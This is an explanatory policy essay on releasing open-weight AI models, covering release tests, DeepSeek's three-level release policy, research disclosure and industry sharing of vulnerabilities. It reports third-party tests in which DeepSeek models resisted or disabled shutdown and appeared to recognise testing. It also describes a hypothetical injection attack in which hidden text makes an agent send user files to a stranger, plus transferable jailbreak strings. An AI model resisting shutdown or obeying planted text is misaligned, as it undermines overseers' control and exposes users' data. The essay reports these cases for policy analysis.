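Developers sometimes train their models towards well-known public benchmarks, which could make the models look closer to the frontier than they are. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. If the same correction applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. The post also says the gap may look larger than it is, because researchers often run open models through outside hosts, whose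 versions may perform worse than the originals.

A model that lags behind the best may still be good enough for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that had brought Anthropic its revenue. A lagging model may likewise be good enough for a criminal's purposes.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model in January that can find a new class of software flaws, and keeps the weights private. If an equally capable open model appears in May, withholding the weights has given defenders four months to prepare. That time is useful if the laboratory lets software companies search for the flaws and the companies repair them, but much less useful if nobody prepares. If the lag stays about the same, defenders get a similar warning with each generation of models, so withholding weights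 can be worthwhile even though it never keeps a capability private for long.

Distillation may shorten the lag between open-weight and closed models. But if open-weight developers start withholding models with dangerous abilities, the lag in those abilities could grow even while their published models catch up in everything else.

### Worst-case tests and filtered training data

OpenAI ran a detailed test of marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed that a capable attacker would get the weights, remove the refusals and train the model further, so they tried to do the same first. In biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. In cybersecurity, they trained it on contests in which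 players break into deliberately weak systems.

The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below the company's threshold for "High" risk in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier, and OpenAI decided to publish the gpt-oss weights.

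The comparison with open models is more informative than the one with o3, because people could already run open models without OpenAI's controls. A model weaker than o3 can still add risk if it is stronger than every other open model. The study's results also soon became outdated, because it compared gpt-oss with the models of August 2025. They could not show whether a stronger model from 2026 would be safe to publish. OpenAI had outside experts review its method but decided itself whether to publish.

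Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. When they later tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (small pieces of text). This was more than ten times the resistance of existing methods that add safeguards after the main training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

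If the result holds for larger models, a developer could publish weights with a safeguard that is hard to undo. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. The method also suits biology better than software security, because a model that can write and correct programs has already learned much of what it needs to find their flaws. Hedlin wants the United States to fund more research of this kind and share the methods with China, arguing that a ban on American open models would leave open models to Chinese developers.

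Tests of 2026 models have focused more on how they behave as agents. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it had limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, though it resisted being shut down in some scenarios. The August version was substantially safer than the April one, but Concordia warned that the improvement depended on built-in safeguards that a skilled attacker could get around.

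Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, ran 34 tests on the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after being warned that it was about to be shut down. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

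Fangcun tested the model through DeepSeek's online service, so its results apply to the hosted version. Shutdown tests also address a danger outside the framework of Kapoor and colleagues, which covers only deliberate misuse. An agent that ignores its owner's instructions may cause harm even if nobody misuses it. To estimate the marginal risk of misuse, a tester would still need to compare what attackers can do with the new weights with what they could do before.

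Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a SemiAnalysis study of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. The article also reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Because this changes the model itself, it affects downloaded copies as well as the companies' own services.

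### Attackers and defenders in software and biology

The industry letter of July 2026 assumed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei doubted this. In software, attackers and defenders can use the same skill. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's booking system can help a criminal break in or help the supplier fix the flaw. The supplier has some advantages, because it can search its own code before selling the product and one repair can protect every customer who installs it.

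But customers don't all install repairs at the same speed. A large bank might update its systems within days, while a small clinic runs the old version for another year. The repair can even put the clinic at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. More capable models would speed up this comparison as well as the search for new flaws. Wide access may therefore make well-maintained software safer while making neglected software more dangerous.

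This favours a staged release that would start with selected defenders, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and end with publication of the weights. Once suppliers have made the obvious repairs, there is less reason to keep the weights private. Organisations that can't send sensitive data to a closed service also have good reason to want the weights, as Hugging Face did after the July intrusion.

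Defending against biological threats takes much longer than fixing software flaws. A company can sometimes send out a software repair within hours of writing it, but a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and distributed. Amodei's best-case example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. A four-month lead over open models could let software companies fix many flaws, but it would do little for a country that needed a new vaccine.

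Openness has benefits in biology too. Researchers can adapt published models to study proteins, and a laboratory with confidential patient data can run them on its own computers. A model's answers to written questions may also overstate how much it would help an attacker, who would still need materials and practical skill. These are reasons not to restrict every biology model, but they carry less weight when a model can help someone overcome the practical obstacles, because a single successful attack could harm a very large number of people and defenders might have no quick response.

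The argument for withholding weights is therefore stronger in biology than in software, but delaying publication by a few months achieves less there. A developer that finds a serious biological danger would do better to remove the dangerous ability from the model than to publish the same model later. Other developers, including those in other countries, would have to do the same.

### DeepSeek's three levels

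On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide whether to publish a model's weights. The company has built its reputation on open weights and says it will keep publishing them. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that the policy covers the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek will assess what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

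DeepSeek will assess publishing a model's weights separately from offering access through its website or API. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for the online service doesn't permit publishing the weights. DeepSeek could therefore offer a model to customers without publishing the weights, much as OpenAI or Anthropic does.

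DeepSeek then places the model at one of three levels by comparing it with existing models:

- L1 models are less capable in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish them after an ordinary safety assessment.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but remain below the frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close the risk comes to its "red lines", the limits beyond which it considers a risk unacceptable. It must also apply safeguards, preferably ones that still work after a download, and consider releasing the model in stages.
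- L3 models match or exceed the frontier in that area. DeepSeek will not publish their weights unless the analysis shows a margin of safety below the red line and the company records it internally.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek's internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 or above. DeepSeek will also test models without the filters that surround its online service. 程 lists this test among the conditions for L2, whereas TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes it as a requirement for every open-weight candidate. Testing without filters reflects what a downloader gets more closely than testing the public chatbot does. It is less severe than OpenAI's gpt-oss test unless DeepSeek also removes the refusals trained into the model and tries to strengthen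 its dangerous abilities.

Three hypothetical models show how the levels work. In this example, each area has a test scored out of 100. The strongest existing open model scores 60 in every area, and the frontier model scores 80.

| Invented model | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological | Manipulation | Loss of control | Highest level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Translation model | 35 | 30 | 55 | 25 | L1 |
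| Coding model | 70 | 45 | 50 | 55 | L2 |
| Biology model | 40 | 85 | 30 | 20 | L3 |

The translation model scores below 60 everywhere, so DeepSeek could publish it once it had passed the ordinary assessment.

The coding model reaches L2 because of its score for cyberattacks. DeepSeek would have to test it without filters, apply safeguards and compare the remaining risk with the red line. It might give the model to a few security companies before publishing the weights. The committee could then approve or refuse the release.

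DeepSeek classifies each area separately, so the biology model's score of 85 would exceed the frontier score of 80 even though the model would look weak in a general ranking. DeepSeek would keep the weights private unless it could document a margin of safety. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, use a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The company could also assess the model for its online service, where it can monitor users.

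Now suppose a competitor publishes weights that score 75 for cyberattacks. The coding model still scores 70, but it falls from L2 to L1 because a stronger open model exists. This reflects marginal risk, since withholding the coding model would no longer deny attackers much. But a series of small steps by different companies could raise the level of risk that everyone accepts. DeepSeek says it will record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. This could help the committee notice such a rise, if it reviews old decisions as new models appear.

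Most of DeepSeek's ambitious releases would need the committee's approval. Any developer that wants to publish the best open model in one of these areas is by definition aiming for L2 or higher. L3 would apply less often while open models remain several months behind, although a specialised model could reach it without leading overall.

### Who judges the result

Anthropic has called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, and its position now overlaps with DeepSeek's. Both companies accept that weights need attention before they are published, and both would test for cyber and biological dangers and for loss of human control. They would also make release easier for less capable models. Anthropic does not object to open weights in themselves, and DeepSeek no longer assumes that every model should be published.

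Each proposal also suits its author's business. Anthropic competes with cheaper open models. DeepSeek gains users by publishing weights and would lose some of that advantage if an outside authority could stop a release. DeepSeek's policy also covers harmful manipulation, which was not among the three risks in Anthropic's July proposal.

They differ most on who decides. Amodei's November plan would give a regulator the final decision, whereas DeepSeek gives it to its own committee. That committee has at least seven people, drawn from management and from the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The people who judge the risk may therefore include those who built the model and those who want to launch it.

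DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each general-purpose model, including a summary of test results and the reasons for the release decision. But it records the L3 safety margin internally, and Actualno reports that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and the early international discussion of these risks. Two careful experts could therefore disagree about whether the same test results leave a wide enough margin.

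DeepSeek's record gives outsiders a reason to want more than a promise. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test for severe threats and be open about their models' abilities and limits. A year later, the publication Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documents for DeepSeek V3.2, though the company may have run tests without publishing them. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies across the industry will follow their voluntary safety policies, particularly when these conflict with commercial interests.

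The Concordia assessment was a step towards outside scrutiny. DeepSeek paid for it but agreed not to review, change or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. However, Concordia also has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek, according to Báo Mới. Concordia can publish an unwelcome result, but that does not give it the power to stop a release.

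Anthropic also decides when to release its own models, and its evaluators have no general power to overrule it. Its proposal would change this for Anthropic and its competitors. In the meantime, Anthropic and DeepSeek could agree on which existing models to use for comparison and how to test weights without safeguards, while still making their own release decisions. A common test would not be enough for them to agree on the hypothetical coding model. Given the same score of 70, DeepSeek's committee could accept a safety margin that only insiders had seen, while a regulator of the kind Amodei wants could keep the weights private.

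## Publishing research and sharing confidential findings

Publishing research is a separate decision from releasing weights. DeepSeek can publish a model's weights without disclosing the safety margin that justified the release, and another laboratory can keep a model private while explaining in a paper how it works. Members of a shared forum would have to agree on what to tell the public, what to tell only each other, and how long to keep findings confidential.

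### What a paper gives away

A paper on a new model can describe its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and the calculations in each. Publishing these details mostly helps competitors. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, but Google was late to capitalise on it, as Sherwood News recalls in *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

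Published training methods can help competitors even more, because they show how to get better results from the same computing power. In January 2025, DeepSeek explained how it had taught its R1 model to reason by rewarding correct answers, and other groups reproduced the effect in small models within weeks. DeepSeek gave up part of its lead, but it gained a reputation, and many researchers built on its work.

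When a company describes its training data, authors can find out whether it used their books, and testers can check whether the model had already seen the test questions. But disclosure mainly exposes the company to lawsuits and informs its rivals, so it has little reason to volunteer the information.

Publishing evaluation results helps customers and regulators, and it helps the developer when the results are good. If the developer also publishes the test questions, outsiders can repeat the test, but other developers can train their models on the answers.

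Dangerous findings, such as a working jailbreak, are the most difficult to share because the details that help defenders check their own systems also help attackers break into them. Sometimes researchers can publish a result without releasing the material they used to obtain it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists the Virology Capability Test among the research the Forum has supported through the AI Safety Fund. The test's creators reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on practical laboratory questions, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, but they kept the questions private.

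### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published a paper on the design but released only the smallest version of the model, because it feared that people would use the largest for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, an approach that became known as staged release. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

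Some researchers called the delay a publicity stunt. It also could not last long, because OpenAI had withheld the weights but described enough of the method in its paper for others to copy the work if they could pay for the training. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the largest model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

In May 2021 the Partnership on AI tried to turn this experience into general norms, with six recommendations for responsible publication. Researchers should discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers. Research managers should review those harms early in a project and commend staff who point them out. Conferences and journals should consider them in peer review and set up a separate process for high-risk papers. The recommendations let each group decide what to withhold, and the two for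 conferences and journals could not affect a company that stopped submitting its work to them.

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 contained many test results and a long account of the model's risks, but it left out the model's size, architecture, training data, hardware and training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. OpenAI also held back GPT-4's weights, as it had with GPT-2, but it had explained the earlier model.

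### What developers publish now

The most detailed comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compile. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern inputs such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and each company could then contest its score.

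The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only nine indicators stayed the same, several others became stricter, and half as many companies wrote their own reports. But some disclosure did decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Among the large laboratories, Google scored 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. The paper gives Anthropic's score as 46 in one passage and 43 in another. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle, although Wan and colleagues knew of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

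Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average, but mostly because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The best-known open developers and the closed laboratories differ more clearly in their scores on particular topics.

**Share of indicators met in four areas, 2025 (percent)**

| Company | Flagship model | Model information | Computing power | Risks | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
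| DeepSeek | Open weights | 75 | 44 | 20 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Open weights | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | Open weights | 75 | 22 | 20 | 29 |
| IBM | Open weights | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0 | 0 | 60 | 71 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25 | 0 | 60 | 57 |
| Google | Closed | 0 | 11 | 20 | 43 |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta publish more about how they built their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about what could go wrong with theirs. A forum that defined transparency by only one of these kinds of disclosure would make one group look good and the other look secretive.

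Neither group says much about data. The 13 companies scored an average of 15% for disclosing the properties of their training data. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. No company adequately showed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. It even published the cost of its Granite model, roughly $10 million. But IBM sells to other companies, which want assurances about data and risk, and it does not compete to build the most capable models. OpenAI would give away more valuable secrets if it disclosed as much.

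Open-weight developers also have a practical excuse for publishing little about how people use their models, since they cannot see what happens on other people's computers. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, found that guidance on reporting the effects of open models faces significant practical obstacles. The excuse has limits, however, because the index gives credit to a company that admits it lacks some information and names who has it. IBM scored 80% on usage data.

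The index judged Chinese developers by two 2025 models, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, to which DeepSeek had added technical details and safety information at the reviewers' request. Moonshot and Z.ai also published long technical reports that year on their Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 models. Such reports help other engineers but don't make a model fully open. Smith and colleagues note that R1 falls in Class III, the lowest of the Model Openness Framework's three classes, because DeepSeek withheld the data. Safety results remain much scarcer, although DeepSeek promised in December 2026 to publish summaries of its tests, which could help if it follows through.

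### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former staff described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers sometimes held papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely.

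Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily as it once did. Her company builds AI tools for science and benefits when other people's research is free to read. Still, more than two million researchers have used AlphaFold 2, according to Sherwood News, which suggests what the public can lose when a laboratory stops publishing.

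The scientists also said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Safety hardly explains withholding the first kind, since knowing that Gemini did worse than another model wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. The work on OpenAI's models is more ambiguous, because withholding it would protect OpenAI's users while the weaknesses remained, provided that DeepMind had told OpenAI about them.

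A company that keeps a finding secret for safety should be willing to tell the people who can act on it, such as the developer of an affected model or a government evaluator. It should also be able to name the harm it fears and what would make publication safe, such as a repair, and then publish once that happens. A company protecting its business would mainly want to keep the finding from rivals, and would have no reason to publish it once the danger had passed.

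Comparing companies also helps, because a company's claim that disclosure would be unsafe looks weaker if several others disclose the same thing and no harm follows. For example, eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, describe how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues say Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for not answering other questions.

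Such evidence cannot show whether a company withheld research for safety or for competitive advantage when it had both motives. For example, publishing a training method that made a model much better at designing viruses would help both rivals and attackers. Outsiders could judge the decision to withhold it only if the company wrote down its reasons at the time and let somebody independent read them.

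### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

A shared forum would have to accommodate two different ways of sharing information. Laboratories usually pass a dangerous finding to a few trusted recipients, while open-source developers do much of their work in public, where anyone can read a proposed change and the discussion about it. Open-source members could not explain the forum's decisions to their own contributors if it kept everything confidential, and the laboratories would stop bringing it their most dangerous findings if it published everything.

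The Frontier Model Forum has built its system around confidentiality. All its member companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or tamper with it, including who might be behind them;
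- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

Only member companies receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes nine purposes for which they may use it, all connected with safety or security. For instance, a member may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test its own model or to generate training examples that teach the model to resist it, but not to learn how to make its products more capable. The arrangement also protects intellectual property and is meant to keep members within competition law.

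The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements in members' models but gives no numbers, so outsiders can't verify this. In February 2026 it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and it was still working on this in May.

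The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from legally required reports to governments. It argues that companies would share less if a remark to a rival's engineer could create a legal duty to file a report. This separation sensibly protects early warnings, but a regulator may never hear about many of them.

Private sharing can bring out research that a company would otherwise keep to itself. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, makes this argument, suggesting that a laboratory's lawyers and press officers would more readily approve sharing safety research with other laboratories than publishing it. But laboratories might also privately share work that they would once have published. The Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly shift disclosure from public to private channels.

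The channel now also has a more commercial use. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese companies that distilled their models in breach of their terms, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. American laboratories say that copied models may lack safeguards against helping someone create a deadly pathogen. According to an unnamed source, US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year. Catching fraudulent accounts arguably fits the agreement's category of threats. But a Chinese open-weight developer that joined would be seeking safety warnings through a channel that its rivals also use to detect distillation by Chinese companies.

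### One flaw in several models

Suppose a member of the Forum discovers that a pattern of text, hidden in an ordinary document, makes its AI agent send the user's files to a stranger. The member's researchers download some open-weight models and find that the same text works on two of them, one from a European developer and one from a Chinese developer, neither of which belongs to the Forum.

Different models can share the same flaws. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used open-weight models to find strings of characters that made the models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, less often, Claude. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

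In the invented case, the laboratory should start with the people who can protect the most users while keeping the secret among the fewest:

1. On the first day it tells its own engineers, who block the pattern on the company's service. All its customers are then protected against that version of the attack.
2. Within a day or two it tells the developers of the other affected models. It can reach Forum members through the private channel, but has to write to the two open-weight developers directly.
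3. Once those developers confirm the flaw, they and the laboratory tell the companies that host the open models for paying customers. Each host can filter dangerous documents for thousands of customers at once.
4. They warn government security agencies, sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or if a hospital or power company depends on one of the models.
5. Finally they publish a notice for everyone who runs a downloaded copy, together with a filter to install.

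Step two may be harder than it looks, because the laboratory might have no obvious place to send a serious warning. In the 2025 index, DeepSeek and Alibaba received no points for monitoring after release, an area that includes a clear public process for reporting flaws.

Who hears about a flaw first matters to the companies too. Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon researchers found prompts that bypassed some of the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive discussed this with US officials, and the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models followed. Both companies belong to the Forum, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. If Amazon had not already warned Anthropic, the government heard about the flaw before the company that could fix it.

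By the time of the public notice, the two open-weight developers may have retrained their models to resist the hidden text and published new weights. But every copy downloaded earlier still has the flaw, and so do the fine-tuned and quantized versions that other people made from the old weights. To fix those versions, their makers would have to repeat their work on the corrected model. The developers have no list of who has the flawed files and cannot change them remotely.

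The danger is to honest users who keep running an old copy. A criminal who only wants a model without safeguards can already download the weights and train the safeguards out, so an ordinary jailbreak adds little to what he can do. But the hidden text lets him attack someone else's agent, so the agent's owner needs the warning.

### Deadlines borrowed from software security

Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products have argued for decades about whether to keep those flaws secret. Companies sometimes ignored private reports for months, while immediate publication forced a repair but gave attackers a head start. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the developer privately, allows a fixed period for repair, and then publishes.

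Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the developer fixes the flaw in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix. It allows only seven days for a fix when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Open-source projects also accept secrecy if it is short. Distributors of the Linux operating system prepare fixes on a private mailing list that limits secrecy to 14 days.

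Such a rule gives the laboratories time in which only a few people know about the flaw. It also gives the open-source side a date on which everyone will know, so that no company can withhold an embarrassing report indefinitely by calling it sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement offers only the initial period of secrecy. It helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published, but this is a courtesy among members, with no deadline and no warning for anyone else.

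The software rules fit much of the AI industry unchanged. Programs that load weights, connect agents to databases or filter requests are ordinary software, and their developers can repair them. The attackers who entered Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited two weaknesses of this kind. The rules also fit closed models fairly well when they run on the developer's own computers, because one company can protect all its users and then publish the finding.

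A 90-day disclosure deadline suits open-weight models less well. Many copies will still be vulnerable after 90 days, or after a year, but waiting longer does not help their users, who can learn of the danger only from a public notice. It would make more sense to base the deadline on how long the large hosts need to install filters, and to publish a filter with the notice. Some models will have no developer to notify, because the company has closed or moved on.

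A developer cannot always say that it has repaired a flaw in a model. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and test it, but retraining a model may stop one version of the hidden text from working and not a slightly reworded one. The finder and the developer could therefore disagree about whether the repair is good enough to begin the waiting period before publication.

Publishing after 90 days fails when the finding is a dangerous capability. If a laboratory learns that an open-weight model gives useful help with a biological weapon when asked certain questions, no repair will remove that ability from the copies already in circulation, and publishing the questions would give them to anyone who wants such a weapon. The laboratory could publish that the model has this ability and withhold the method, as the virology researchers did with their questions. Someone outside the company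 would then have to check periodically that the secret still protects the public, because companies could otherwise label any awkward result a dangerous capability and keep it secret forever.

A forum that used deadlines would also have to warn developers outside it. The laboratory in the example might hesitate to send a working attack to a Chinese competitor, which could try it on the laboratory's own service. The laboratory can remove most of that risk by blocking the attack on its service first. Because the competitor's weights are public, the laboratory can also test that model itself and report only how it fails, without revealing how its own model works.

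## Who pays for common rules and who gains from them

Warning a rival about a flaw takes a laboratory some staff time. Tests before release, outside audits and waiting periods are much more expensive, and a rule that is trivial for one developer can be ruinous for another. Companies and nonprofits therefore have material reasons to prefer some rules over others, whatever they believe about safety.

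### What each group earns from

A closed laboratory sells access to its model, usually by the token. Townhall's *America Won’t Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026), an opinion column in favour of open models, cites a Georgia Tech estimate that closed models cost about $1.86 per million tokens and open ones about $0.23. At those prices, a company that uses a billion tokens a day would pay $1,860 a day to a closed laboratory or $230 to a company that hosts an open-weight model. If it switches to the open model, the laboratory loses $1,860 a day in revenue. The host spends part of the $230 on chips and electricity, and the model's developer gets nothing unless it is also the host or charges for a licence.

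Cloud hosts therefore have an interest in free weights, since they can sell a product that somebody else paid to develop. Nvidia's interest is less direct, because closed models run on its chips too. It gains if lower prices lead people to use much more AI, and it gains from having many customers instead of a few large ones, some of which are trying to rely on it less. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that OpenAI unveiled its own chip in June and that Anthropic is hiring a team to design one.

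Meta sells advertising, and in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that one reason it published Llama was that selling access to models was not its business. A company in that position can also use outsiders' improvements in its own products.

Customers want low prices and control. A report by Republicans on the House homeland security committee and the House committee on China examined three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. According to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, all three said they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when bought as a service. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received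 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Its users are probably shopping around, so the figure is weak evidence about large companies with a contract at one laboratory. But it also excludes people who run downloaded models privately.

Universities and research nonprofits depend on grants, and sometimes on computing power that companies donate, rather than on selling chips or access to models. So they care most about keeping fixed costs low and being able to study the models that others build.

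These interests make it easy to accuse anyone of bad faith. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. A critic could also accuse Nvidia of promoting cheap models to defend its own business.

### One testing duty on two budgets

Suppose a new rule requires every developer of a capable model to test it for dangerous abilities, and the tests cost $10 million a year. A closed laboratory with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a nonprofit that publishes open-weight models on an annual budget of $30 million would spend a third of its budget.

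Lawmakers could exempt models below a capability threshold. The nonprofit would then pay nothing for a model below the threshold but $10 million if next year's model crossed it. To avoid that cost, it may keep the model just below the threshold or stop publishing models. A revenue threshold would avoid this problem, but it would also exempt the nonprofit's most dangerous model, which criminals could download and misuse however little the nonprofit earns.

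The state could also pay for the tests, or charge all developers the same percentage of their income. Testing both models costs $20 million and the two developers have a combined income of $10.03 billion, so the charge would be about 0.2%.

**Who pays in the invented example**

| Arrangement | Laboratory | Nonprofit | Taxpayers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each developer pays for its own tests | $10 million (0.1%) | $10 million (33%) | $0 |
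| Capability threshold, nonprofit's model below it | $10 million (0.1%) | $0 | $0 |
| Capability threshold, nonprofit's model above it | $10 million (0.1%) | $10 million (33%) | $0 |
| Publicly funded tests | $0 | $0 | $20 million |
| Equal percentage of income | $19.94 million (0.2%) | $60,000 (0.2%) | $0 |

Delay would cost the laboratory more than the fee. Suppose its new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year and the tests delay the launch by 30 days. The laboratory would lose about $82 million in sales, eight times what the tests cost. The nonprofit loses no sales by waiting, so it would bargain hardest over the fee, while a laboratory would bargain hardest over the length of a review, even if both thought the tests worthwhile.

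Publicly funded testing already exists on a small scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its methods also suit open-weight models.

The centre's capacity depends on Congress. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin backed amendments to increase the centre's authorised funding and said it should perhaps get still more. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive describes another House bill that would create testbeds for AI security with federal laboratories and private partners. If the money ran short, developers would have to queue, and the laboratory in the example would lose $2.7 million for each day it waited.

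### Europe's exemption and where it ends

The European Union's AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four basic duties: to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. The provider of an open-source model is exempt from the first two if it publishes the weights and describes the architecture, but it must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

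The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret the AI Act's open-source exemption narrowly. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, so Llama 2's licence does not qualify. The provider also must not charge for the model. But a summary of the training data is enough, so the exemption is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

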